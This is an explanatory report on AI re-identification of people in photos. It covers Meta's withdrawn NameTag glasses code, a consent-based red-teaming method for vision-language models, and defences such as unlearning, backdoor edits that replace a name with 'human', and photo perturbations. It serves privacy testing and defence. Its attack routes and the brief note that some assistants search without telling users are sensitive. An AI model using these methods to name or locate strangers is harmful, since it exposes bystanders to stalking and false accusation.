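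Even a perfectly reliable refusal to name people in photos would not have applied to I-XRAY, the Harvard students' camera-glasses demonstration, because its language model worked only with text.

Broader refusals can block harmless requests. A model that declined to name anyone shown in an image couldn't read out the caption under a newspaper photo or describe a team sheet. A more precise rule might let the model repeat a name printed beside a person but not search for a stranger's name. The rule would have to apply to the assistant's search tools as well as to its reading of the photo.

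### The case for naming people

Blind people have a strong case for looser rules. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with low vision, on an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. By September 2023, it had 16,000 testers asking for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including those of people they met or saw in social media posts. They pointed out that sighted people get this information just by looking.

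OpenAI responded by designing the product to describe people's faces without naming them. It left open whether blind users should have special treatment, and hoped eventually to let them identify people "just like sighted people do".

The comparison with sighted people supports only a narrow permission to identify faces. A sighted person recognises friends, colleagues and some celebrities, but can't look at a stranger and know her name. A tool that recognised only people who had agreed to be on the user's list would give the user most of this ability. It would still have to scan every nearby face for matches, without strangers' consent. A developer could reduce this intrusion by deleting the data from unmatched faces immediately.

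Errors are also a particular problem for people who can't see the person being identified, because they have fewer ways to notice a wrong name, although in conversation they can ask. Be My Eyes testers complained that the assistant sometimes made basic mistakes with great confidence.

Journalists could use identification to find out who is in a leaked photo or a video of a protest. A suggested name might save hours if the journalist confirms it with other evidence. But the model can't distinguish a reporter from a stalker, and the false accusations against uninvolved people after Henry Nowak's death show what can happen when users treat a suggested name as confirmed. Allowing identification only of public figures would help with many political stories without exposing every protester in the background.

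Archives are perhaps the easiest case, because many people in old photographs are dead. OpenAI raised the example of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who died in 1954, when it asked whether models should identify public figures. Naming him in an uncaptioned photo would help historians and harm almost nobody. But models are most likely to recognise people who already have captioned photos online, and archives usually need more help identifying everyone else. For those people, it might work better to use a separate face-recognition system to check faces against a list of known staff or local residents, and have an archivist check the results.

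Advocacy groups object on behalf of people who don't want strangers to recognise them. EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026) quotes more than 70 organisations, which warned Meta that abuse victims, immigrants, protesters and others rely on "some degree of practical anonymity in public". A rule that protected only people absent from a model's training data would not help any of them if the product also had a face database.

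### NameTag

In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add a face recognition feature called Name Tag to its smart glasses, possibly that year. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes concerns that the feature might identify people who have public accounts on services such as Instagram.

An internal memo proposed launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when Meta expected civil society groups to be busy with other matters, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, wrote to federal and state regulators on the day of the *Times* report, asking them to stop the plan (EPIC, 2026).

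In a letter dated 17 March, Democratic senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley questioned Meta about face recognition (Senator Markey's office, 2026). *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, an announcement from Senator Merkley's office, acknowledges possible benefits for blind users but warns that Meta's glasses could help normalize mass surveillance.

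On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that much of the face-recognition system was already in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Meta hadn't switched the feature on, but it had added core components as early as January. Two outside researchers examined the app and reproduced key parts of the analysis.

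The code describes a conventional face-recognition system:

1. One model detects faces in the picture from the glasses.
2. Another crops them.
3. A third turns each face into a biometric template, or faceprint.
4. The app compares the faceprint with those stored on the phone.
5. If one matches, the wearer gets an alert. If none does, the app saves the face in a folder marked "pending".

The system joins template matching to an assistant. It doesn't depend on a vision-language model having learned anyone's name, so training the assistant to refuse to answer "who is this?" wouldn't limit it. The wearer could identify only people whose faceprints were on the phone, and WIRED couldn't establish who those people were.

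A May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met", which suggests a list of acquaintances. But the code allowed Meta to send updates to the phone's database, so the company could in principle have added people the wearer had never met. Meta told Engadget that it was "not building a central face database", which is compatible with either design because the matching would happen on the phone.

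The size of the list would also affect how often the glasses gave strangers the wrong name:

expected false alerts = strangers seen × faces on the list × false match rate

Suppose the system wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. With 500 acquaintances on the list, a wearer who passes 200 strangers would get about one false alert. With 100,000 people on the list, the same wearer would get 200 on average, or one per stranger. A system that covered public Instagram accounts would therefore need a far lower error rate per comparison than one that covered friends.

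Meta removed the face-recognition software from the app a day after the report. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, had responded that the company couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". WIRED's *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App* found that the new version retained only fragments, including an inactive link for opening a recognised person's profile. Meta wouldn't say whether it had meant the feature for blind users, or whether it still intended to build it. The company could add the code again in an update.

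On 29 October, Wyden and Markey sent Meta a broader letter asking what safety testing it had done before releasing its glasses and how it protected bystanders. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), the senators criticise Meta for keeping images from the glasses to train AI systems with human reviewers' help, but don't mention NameTag. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that they gave Meta until 25 November to reply.

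## How should a model be red-teamed for re-identification?

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people try to make a system behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the problem. For re-identification, testers try to identify people from photos, with those people's permission. A good test shows which of the four routes led to each name and how often the model gives strangers the wrong name.

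### Choosing an adversary

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary by the information they already have, what they can do with it, and what they want to learn. A tester should define all three before starting, because the same answer may be useless to one adversary and sufficient for another.

| Adversary | Already has | Tools | What counts as success |
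|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who photographed Clara Whitmore | One photo | A chat model without web search | Her full name |
| A reader of her pseudonymous account | Ten photos with captions | A chat model with web search | Her name, or an account that uses it |
| A violent ex-partner | Her name and a recent photo | A chat model with web search | Her address |
| Someone who knows where she works | One photo, and portraits of all 80 staff | A chat model that compares photos | A shortlist of five that includes her |

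Each kind of success needs a baseline. For example, five people picked at random from the 80 staff would include Whitmore about 6% of the time. A very common name doesn't single anyone out, so the tester might require a second detail, such as an employer.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues put a recognisable face in their most serious category, alongside passport numbers, because they consider it identifying on its own. But a face leads to a name only if the adversary has something to match it with, such as a face search engine or a model that has learned the face. A red-team test should measure whether the adversary can make this match instead of assuming it.

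It also helps to give people the same task, because that shows how much a model adds to what someone with a search engine can already do. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) made a similar comparison by having people and models infer 12 private attributes from the same synthetic profiles. The people took about 486 minutes and the fastest model took 57, and every model was more accurate than the people were on average. The study didn't ask anyone to name a person, though.

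### Who should be in the photos?

The groups below would suit a test of a commercial chat model. Everyone except the synthetic faces would have agreed to take part.

| Group | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 50 | Whether the model will name anyone from a photo |
| People with some captioned photos online, such as academics | 100 | How far this extends beyond celebrities |
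| People with almost no captioned photos online | 100 | The risk to private people |
| People absent from the training data | 300 | The false-positive rate |
| Synthetic faces | 100 | How often the model invents personal details |

The fourth group is the hardest to recruit, because it is difficult to know that someone is absent from the training data. More than half of the actors whom Hintersdorf and colleagues expected to be missing from LAION-400M turned out to be in it. If the training data is public, the tester can search the captions. Otherwise, the best candidates are people whose first captioned photos appeared after the developer finished collecting data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses the same idea for text, with newer Wikipedia entries as the controls for older ones. Such people also help separate search from stored association, because the model can find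 them on the web but can't have learned their faces in training.

Testers can also control the training. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models on a known "memory set", then tests whether related images make them reveal its private information. This way, testers know exactly who was in the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning on a small set of records is very different from training on billions of web images, so the resulting leak rates are weak evidence of how much a released model would leak.

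The people absent from the training data should resemble those in it in age, sex, background and style of photo. An example from text shows what can go wrong without matched controls. One earlier method treats a quotation as memorised if a short enough prompt can make the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, the method found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that it also found one for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

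Synthetic faces have a similar weakness because they often look like polished portraits, which a model may treat differently from snapshots of real people. They are useful for counting the details a model invents, but they can't replace real people who are absent from the training data.

### Why not test on strangers?

Testing a model on private people without their consent can cause the harm under study. Successful tests give the tester strangers' names or addresses, and a list of the people who were easiest to find. Even a failed test sends a stranger's face to a company that may keep it. Checking the model's answers also requires investigating the people in the images.

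Public availability doesn't confer consent, as *Whose record is this?* (2026), a study of personalised models, notes in its ethics statement. Agreeing to be filmed doesn't mean agreeing to be identified, either. For *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a set of blurred video footage, vendors obtained explicit consent from the people in 70% of the material, yet the licence still prohibits biometric identification. Testers who reuse a dataset need to check for such terms.

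Shahariar and colleagues did not recruit volunteers for *PII-VisBench*. To confirm that their low-visibility subjects had little presence online, they ran reverse image searches on strangers' photos, which could have revealed who some of them were. If they had recruited volunteers, they could have asked them about their online presence instead.

A drawback of requiring consent is that volunteers may be unusual. The Hacker News users whom Lermen and colleagues tested had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner is unlikely to volunteer, and a tester shouldn't press them to. Testers can partly solve this by asking volunteers for the kind of photos they would post from a pseudonymous account. Using fictional people, like those in *MultiPriv*, avoids the problem altogether, but it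 can't show whether a model would recognise or find anyone real.

A volunteer can't consent for other people. A test that looks for Whitmore's address would also expose the people she lives with, so the tester should ask for their consent too, and should crop passers-by out of the photos.

### Testing with the name alone

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, describe an "auditor's dilemma". To find out whether a model has learned someone's face, an auditor usually has to give the model that person's face and name, which is a new exposure. Their alternative for CLIP-style models uses only the name:

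1. The auditor starts with random noise in place of a photo and adjusts it until its embedding fits the name as closely as possible.
2. The auditor repeats this from several random starting points.
3. The auditor records how well the results fit the name and how much they differ from one another.
4. The auditor does the same for strings of gibberish.
5. If the name produces a much closer and more consistent fit than the gibberish does, the auditor concludes that it was in the training data.

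Gibberish is a poor control for a name, however. A model trained on nothing about this particular Clara Whitmore would still have been trained on data about many other Claras, and could treat her name as more meaningful than random letters. Invented but plausible names would be a fairer comparison. The method also can't distinguish people who share a name, and it requires access to the model's weights. It could be useful for screening an open model before asking anyone for photos, but a positive result would need confirming.

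### Separating the four routes

Testers should take new photos of the volunteers, so that the model can't have seen them in training. They should also remove the location data that phones store in image files, start a new conversation each time, and use an account that has no history and no connection to the volunteer. Otherwise the model might get the name from something other than the photo, as Meta's assistant apparently did with Kalie Robins's daughters.

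The tester then shows the model several versions of each photo. The results below are invented and cover 100 people with some presence online. Web search is on only in the last row.

| What the model receives | Correct, out of 100 | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The full photo | 14 | The model can identify the person by some route |
| The face only | 3 | It learned the face in training |
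| The photo with the person covered | 9 | It used the surroundings |
| The photo with all text covered | 4 | It didn't need signs, badges or logos |
| The full photo and five labelled portraits | 62 | It matched the faces (chance would be 20) |
| The name and a question about the person's employer, without a photo | 8 | It learned the fact in training |
| The full photo, with web search on | 35 | It may have found the name online |

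In this example, the model mostly relied on text in the images. Covering the text removed ten of the 14 correct names, and the model could identify only three people from the face alone. Web search added 21 names, so a developer would protect this group better by restricting search than by removing faces from the training data.

The question about Whitmore's employer helps show how the model got its answer. If it answers correctly from her photo but not from her name, it probably worked out the employer from the picture. If it can answer from either, it may have recognised her and recalled the fact.

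These comparisons can mislead in two main ways. First, a model may do worse on an edited photo just because the photo looks strange, as with the cropped and blurred faces in Webster and Furon's study. To check this, the tester can cover an equally large but irrelevant part of the background and see whether accuracy also falls. Second, a person may be identifiable by more than one route. If a model can name Whitmore from either her face or her badge, covering just one changes nothing, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester can avoid this mistake by testing each clue alone as well as removing it.

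The tester should also confirm from the system's logs that "search off" really means off. Some assistants search without telling the user.

### One try or many?

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail to name someone on one try and succeed on the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a formula for the number of tries. If the chance of a correct answer on each try is q, then the number of tries needed to see it at least once with probability P is

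n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

In their example, a language model had a 16.2% chance of reciting a particular passage. The standard single-try test missed it, but 17 random tries would reveal it with 95% probability. If the model had a 5% chance of producing a name, it would take 59 tries to reveal the name with the same probability. Shahariar and colleagues asked each question three times, which would reveal such a name 14% of the time.

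More tries also produce more wrong names. If a model wrongly names a stranger on 1% of tries, and each try is independent, it will wrongly name 9.6% of strangers at least once in ten tries. A tester who counts the right name appearing in any of ten tries as a success must therefore also measure the false-positive rate over ten tries.

The right counting rule depends on whether the adversary can check the answers. As Hayes and colleagues point out, a thief can test a list of possible credit card numbers and keep the one that works. Similarly, someone with ten possible names for Whitmore might check them by looking for a staff portrait that matches her face. If the adversary can't check, it makes more sense to count only the most frequent name.

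When the model can search the web, results may also change as web pages change. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports repeated attempts to identify people from 17 pieces of text. Depending on the model, two runs on the same day disagreed in zero to two cases, and runs on different dates disagreed in one or two. That is reassuring, but 17 cases are too few to rule out a larger effect. The tester should record the date and repeat at least some of the searches.

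### How many of the names would be right?

Suppose a model correctly names 60% of the people in its training data and wrongly names 1% of the people who aren't. In a test with 100 people from each group, it would give 60 right names and one wrong one, for a precision of 98%.

Now suppose someone uses the model on photos of 10,000 people, including 100 whose names it has learned. It still names 60 of those 100 correctly, but it also gives wrong names to 1% of the other 9,900 people, which is 99. Its precision is 60 out of 159, or 38%.

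Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. If π is the share of people the model knows, r the share of them it names correctly, w the share of them it names wrongly, and f the false-positive rate for everyone else, then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

In the example, π is 0.01, r is 0.6, w is zero and f is 0.01. A tester should report r, w and f separately so that readers can calculate precision for any group they have in mind.

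For 95% precision among the 10,000 people, the model could give at most three wrong names. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.03%.

### How many people does the test need?

Suppose the model wrongly names none of the n strangers in a test. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, by the calculation used earlier for Hintersdorf and colleagues' eight absent actors, n must be large enough that

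0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. This is why the fourth group above has 300 people. If the model makes one error, the tester needs 473 people to reach the same conclusion, and with two errors, 628. They must be different people, not extra photos of the same ones.

Showing that a model wrongly names fewer than 0.03% of strangers would take a test with about 10,000 strangers and no errors. If the rate were 1%, a test with 300 volunteers would find at least one error 95% of the time. But if the rate were 0.3%, 41% of such tests would find no errors, even though only 67% of the model's names would be correct in the earlier example. A 300-person test can therefore reveal a high error rate, but it can't show that the rate is low enough to trust the names the model gives in a crowd.

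If the model gives a score with each name, the tester can set the threshold at the highest score that any absent person received. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows that with N absent people, the false-positive rate of such a threshold averages at most 1/(N + 1), so 99 people are enough for an average rate of 1%. In any one test with 99 people, however, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true rate is above 1%. With 299 people, the chance is 5%. The model may still have learned a person who scores below the threshold, because a different question or photo might have produced a higher score.

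When the people being sought are rare, even a large study can include too few people to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. Lermen and colleagues matched people's older Reddit posts with their newer ones, and report that their method would find 9% of the people it could match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million. They measured the rate on 5,000 people without a match, so a single error would have given a rate of one in 5,000, which is 200 times too high. They must have seen no errors, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06%. At 0.06%, fewer than 2% of the matches the method reported would be correct.

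### Scoring the answers

An automated judge that sees only the model's answer can't tell a real address from an invented one. In the example with 10,000 people, it would count 159 disclosures, although only 60 were true. Shahariar and colleagues found very few correct details when they checked a sample by hand. Because some answers were only placeholders, they also checked whether details such as social security numbers were in a valid format, though a number in a valid format can still be invented.

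Scoring is much easier with volunteers, because they can write down the true answers in advance. A simple program can then compare each reply with the volunteer's answers, and a person can check the unclear cases. The program should run on the tester's own computer, because sending true names and addresses to a commercial model for scoring would share them with another company.

Automatic judges also disagree about what counts as a refusal, so it is best to have two people label a sample independently and to report how often they agree. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked whether images revealed particular private attributes, people agreed with each other 87% of the time, but the models' answers matched people's only 75% to 82% of the time. The models generally reported more private information than people did.

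A full report would include these measures, for each group of people and each version of the photos:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names at fixed precision | Share of known people named correctly when, say, 95% of all names given are right | The share of strangers in the test |
| False-positive rate | Absent people given a name, divided by all absent people | The number of absent people, and tries per person |
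| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by all questions | How the judge treated "I don't know" |
| Disclosure among answers | Answers with personal details, divided by answers that aren't refusals | How many of the details were true |
| Distance error | Distance between the guessed and true locations | The median, and the share within 100 m and 1 km |
| Cost per success | Total cost divided by correct identifications | The cost of failures and of checking the names |

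The cost of each correct name, like precision, depends on how many of the people the model can identify. At ten cents a photo, the search through 10,000 people would cost $1,000, or about $17 for each of the 60 correct names. If checking a name took five minutes, checking all 159 would add about 13 hours of work.

### What do official bodies recommend?

The most detailed official advice comes from France's data protection authority, CNIL, which announced recommendations in July 2025 on how developers can determine whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to their models (CNIL, 2025). In most cases, CNIL expects a developer who trained on personal data to run "re-identification attack tests" and document the results (*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, 2026).

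CNIL asks developers to consider the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, taking into account the cost, time, available technology and any other information that person could get. They should also consider people who shouldn't have access to the model. Developers should start with the easiest attacks and move on to harder ones. If a model resists one attack, that isn't evidence that it will resist another. If an easy attack extracts some personal data, developers can stop and assume that all the personal data in the training set is equally exposed, or continue testing to learn which kinds are harder to extract.

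These tests cover only part of the problem, because CNIL is concerned here with people whose data was used to train the model. A developer could pass them while the model still identified Whitmore from the bag on her chair. A red team should add the tests of context, comparison and search.

In its 18-month *PANAME* project, CNIL is also working with two other French government bodies and a research program to build a software library of privacy tests for AI models. They plan to make at least part of the library open source, which could make results from different developers easier to compare.

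The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) cover systems based on language models and separate a model's risks from those of the product built around it. This distinction matters for systems such as I-XRAY, which uses a face search engine to recognise people. The draft also warns that a risk assessment doesn't by itself justify a product, and may show that the developer shouldn't build it. Its security measures include adversarial testing and red-teaming, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines*. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reports that the committee responsible planned to adopt the guidelines in November 2026.

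In its revised advice to EU institutions on generative AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor emphasises broad principles and doesn't prescribe particular technical measures (EDPS, 2025).

### Storing and reporting the results

A red team that succeeds ends up with a file of faces, names and addresses. It should label the photos with code numbers, store the list of names separately, encrypt both, and set a date for deleting them. Before testing a commercial model, the team should get the developer's agreement not to keep the photos or train on them. Volunteers need to be able to withdraw, which is only possible if the team knows where every copy of their data is.

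The developer should hear about a serious leak before the public does. A useful report includes the model's version, the date, how the leak was produced, the kind of information revealed and the number of people affected. CNIL recommends that developers give users a way to report such incidents. If an extraction amounts to a data breach that is likely to put people at risk, the developer must notify CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, the developer must also tell the people affected. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

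Volunteers should be able to find out what the model revealed about them, along with the source if the tester knows it. Someone whose address came from an old web page may be able to get the page removed. Testers should also handle wrong answers carefully, since an invented name or address may belong to a real person who never agreed to take part.

The published version should contain totals and invented examples, not individual results. It should describe the method in enough detail for others to judge it, but not enough to give them a working tool. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, its exact prompts and its settings for this reason. That makes their results harder to reproduce, so a tester who does the same should let the developer or another trusted research group repeat the test privately.

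## Can the link between person and name be removed or blocked?

Developers and users can weaken the link between a face and a name at several points, from the training data to the images an assistant retrieves. Some methods work very well in their own tests, but each blocks only some of the ways to identify a person, and none affects copies of photos and models that other people already have.

### Cleaning the training data

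A model can't learn a name from captions that don't contain it, so the most direct defence is to remove names before training. But automatic removal is rarely complete, and SigLIP could still name many celebrities after its developers had removed personal information. Weak or incomplete blurring of faces has also failed.

*Safe-LLaVA* is a detailed attempt to clean descriptions of people's bodies. The project used GPT-4o to rewrite the training data of LLaVA, an open chat model, so that it no longer revealed anyone's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. GPT-4o followed three rules:

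- If the question asks for one of these traits, the answer becomes a refusal.
- If only the answer mentions a trait, a general word replaces it, so "a young Asian man" becomes "a person".
- If neither mentions a trait, the text stays as it was.

Names are not among the five traits, so this is evidence about how well cleaning works, not about whether a model still recognises anyone. The cleaning also applied only to later training, after LLaVA's image encoder and language model had already learned from ordinary web data.

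The researchers checked 500 random samples by hand. Of the 146 that revealed a trait, GPT-4o had fixed 132, or 90.4%. It had also flagged 28 of the 354 harmless samples, or 7.9%. The 14 it missed or failed to fix correspond to about 17,000 samples in the full dataset of 624,610. If a filter for names missed the same share, a person with 75 captioned photos would still be named in the captions of about seven, which could be enough for a model to learn the name.

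The project's benchmark, PRISM, tests both direct questions about the traits and open requests to describe a picture. GPT-4o refused every direct question, but apparently only 36.2% of its open descriptions avoided all five traits, so its refusal training did not reliably stop it from revealing the same information in descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, refused fewer than one in ten direct questions, and 4.8% of its open descriptions avoided all five traits.

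PRISM's refusal scores need some caution because its two automatic judges can disagree. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to reveal such traits, a GPT-based judge counted 2% of the model's replies to one set of questions about weight as refusals, while a Gemini-based judge counted 96%.

Cleaning did little harm to the model's performance on pictures without people. Safe-LLaVA scored between 0.7 points lower and 3.4 points higher than the original on five general benchmarks. Any loss would be more likely on pictures of people, which this comparison left out.

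### Turning a name into "human"

Retraining a model from scratch for every deletion request would be far too expensive. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) edits existing CLIP-style models instead. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and attackers normally plant them to do harm. Here the trigger is the name of the person who wants to be forgotten.

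1. The developer copies the text encoder and freezes the original.
2. They put the name into ordinary captions in place of a random word, so "A boat on a lake" might become "A boat Clara Whitmore a lake".
3. They train the copy to give each of these captions the embedding that the original gives the same caption with "human" in place of the name.
4. They also train the copy to leave the embeddings of all other captions unchanged.

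Training minimises

loss = −(average similarity between old and new embeddings of ordinary captions) − α × (average similarity between captions with the name and their "human" versions) + β × (size of the change to the weights)

where α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

The edit took a few minutes and required only the person's name. The researchers removed up to 64 celebrities at once. The identity inference test had detected all of them before the edit and detected none afterwards. The model's accuracy at classifying ordinary images fell by only 0.05 percentage points.

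Editing CLIP's text encoder leaves its image encoder unchanged. The image encoder still places photos of Whitmore close to one another and away from photos of other people, so comparing a photo with a labelled portrait identifies her as well as before. Other words may also lead to her. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that after "Arnold Schwarzenegger" is removed, "Terminator" would still match photos of him. Anyone with an unedited copy of the text encoder can also still match Whitmore's photos to her name.

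The edit's effect depends on which half of CLIP a product uses. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use the text encoder, and after the edit Stable Diffusion no longer drew the actor Adam Sandler on request. Many chat models use only the image encoder, so editing the text encoder would not affect them.

The researchers therefore edited the image encoder too. Using about 30 photos of each person, they trained it to map the person's face to the average embedding of many faces. This worked fully for one or two people, but as the number grew, the test began to detect some of them again. With 64 people, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4.7 points. Unlike the spelling of a name, a face changes with angle, light and age, and the embeddings of different faces lie close together. Editing both the image and text encoders brought detection back to zero for every group size, but didn't recover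 the lost accuracy.

### Forgetting a whole person

Newer methods are designed to change less of the model. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) identifies which single layer to change to best remove a person from CLIP. In its example, changing one layer of the image encoder broke the match between Elon Musk's photos and name, and affected other people only slightly. For dedicated face-recognition systems, *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) distinguishes removing the influence of one training photo from making a person impossible to verify, the result that someone asking to be forgotten would presumably want.

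A model can pass a test on a person's name without having forgotten the person. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained open chat models on 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of personal facts. They then used seven unlearning methods to try to make the models forget five of the people, and tested them with questions that hadn't appeared in training. To answer, a model had to give a fact about a person, identify whose record or face an image showed, or combine clues such as family relationships.

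The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. NPO trains the model to make its old answers less likely. MMUnlearner changes only the weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten, and this version is limited to the image side. R2MU alters the model's internal representations.

| | Facts about the five | Identity from a record, image or fact | Combined clues | Facts about the other 55 |
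|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| NPO | 97.1% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 19.5% | 15.5% | 31.1% | 62.8% |
| R2MU | 8.6% | 13.6% | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| Never trained on these people | 8.1% | 13.6% | 28.9% | 7.7% |

NPO had almost no effect. R2MU erased what the model had learned about the five people, but also what it had learned about everyone else. MMUnlearner came fairly close to the bottom row for the people it targeted, but it also erased more than a third of what the model had learned about the others.

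The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B showed the opposite problem. The text-side version of MMUnlearner cut correct facts about the five people to 44.8% and kept 93.7% for everyone else, but the model still answered 75.6% of the questions that combined clues, compared with 71.1% before. Sun and colleagues argue that reducing one risk can increase another. Here the increase is only two questions out of 45, so it is safer to conclude that the model could still answer questions by combining clues.

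Forgetting may also be temporary. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods on a small open model that could recognise ten celebrities, three of whom it was supposed to forget. They conclude that many methods hide an identity instead of removing it, because related context or further training can bring it back. Recovery through context alone is better evidence that the link survived, since a model trained further on labelled photos of the same person could have learned the link again. Unlearning from text can also leave a model's answers about photos largely unchanged, as earlier sections described.

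### Changing the face before posting

People who don't control a model can still alter their photos. Face de-identification is meant to change a face so that recognition systems no longer match it to the original, while keeping features such as expression and gaze. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on 99,928 photos of 2,069 people, using three modern face-recognition systems.

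At a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, three methods stopped the systems from matching 93% to 96% of faces. Seven others stopped at most 27%, and two stopped none. The three successful methods also degraded the photos, scoring between 0.28 and 0.45 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The scale is strict, since a make-up method that barely changed the photos scored only 0.52, but CIAGAN, the lowest of the three, did move the eyes, nose and mouth badly out of place. TIP-IM, which adds a faint pattern to the pixels, had the best balance of protection and photo quality.

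Even a 95% success rate gives limited protection to someone who posts often. If each photo had an independent 5% chance of still matching, an album of 20 would contain at least one match 64% of the time.

Wei and colleagues think earlier studies overstated how well these methods work by testing them on outdated recognition systems. One method, DiffAM, was designed to fool four older systems and had little effect on the three newer ones. The study doesn't test chat models, so its results apply mostly to face search and photo comparison.

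De-identification also leaves Whitmore's name badge legible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, fine-tuned a model to find private text in an image so that software can cover it. The model scored 0.97 out of 1 for both names and addresses on everyday photos from a collection it hadn't trained on, using a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. But the researchers had printed invented details onto the photos in six standard fonts. Text on a creased bag or handwritten envelope would probably be harder to find, and the study's eight types of information don't include school names.

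### Steering what a model writes

*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) protects the same five traits as Safe-LLaVA, but does so by changing the photo. The method first compares a model's internal activity when it writes a revealing description and when it writes a neutral one, and uses the difference to define a direction. It then adjusts the pixels slightly until the photo shifts the model's activity in that direction. A second direction, nearly unrelated to the first, makes the model more likely to refuse direct questions.

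The protection cut mentions of the traits by 59.8% to 85.9% on the three open models used to make it, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about protected images by about a fifth to a quarter. The table shows how far mentions fell when the researchers gave the same photos to other models, along with the effect of random noise of equal strength.

| Model | Random noise | Protection made on LLaVA-1.5 | Protection made on Qwen2.5-VL |
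|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The protection transferred to every model, but weakly to the commercial ones. Noise alone could have produced most of the LLaVA-based version's effect on Claude.

PrivMark isn't meant to hide names, though it may make faces harder to match. Among faces that software could still detect, the average similarity between the original and protected embeddings was 0.50, compared with 0.75 for random noise. The changes were large enough to stop the software from detecting about a third of the faces. Xing and colleagues warn that their evidence doesn't support calling the method a privacy guarantee, and that defending against an adversary who works to undo a known protection remains an open problem.

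### Spoiling photos for training

If an attacker fine-tunes a model on someone's private photos, the defence must instead stop the model from learning the link between person and name. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) change each colour value in the photos by at most 8 steps out of 255, which they describe as imperceptible. The changes push each photo's embedding towards the opposite of its original position. A model trained on the protected photos links the name to this false position, so it no longer gives the name when shown an ordinary new photo of the person.

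With no protection, the fine-tuned model named the person in 94.0% of tests with general requests and 95.2% with specific questions. With every training photo protected, those figures fell to 2.1% and 7.2%, but with 80% protected, they were still 50.7% and 66.5%. Even if Whitmore protected everything she posted from now on, her old photos, the school's staff portrait and her friends' pictures could be enough for the attack to work.

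Ordinary blurring or compression also weakens the protection. The model named the person in roughly 15% to 39% of tests, depending on the strength of the processing. Some of those successes may not involve recognition, because Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the photo, so it would also give Whitmore's name for photos of strangers.

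The method also worked on two other model families, where the attacker's success rate was 3% to 11%, but the researchers made a new set of protected photos for each family. These results therefore don't show that a protected photo would resist a model it wasn't made for.

### Sending the search to the wrong place

Shi and colleagues, whose tests of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are described earlier, also built GeoShift, a system designed to hide where a photo was taken. It picks a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then edits a few revealing details to match. In one example, it changed "Berkeley" on a ship's sign to "Sydney" and an American flag to an Australian one. The better of two versions edited about three details per photo and cost six cents.

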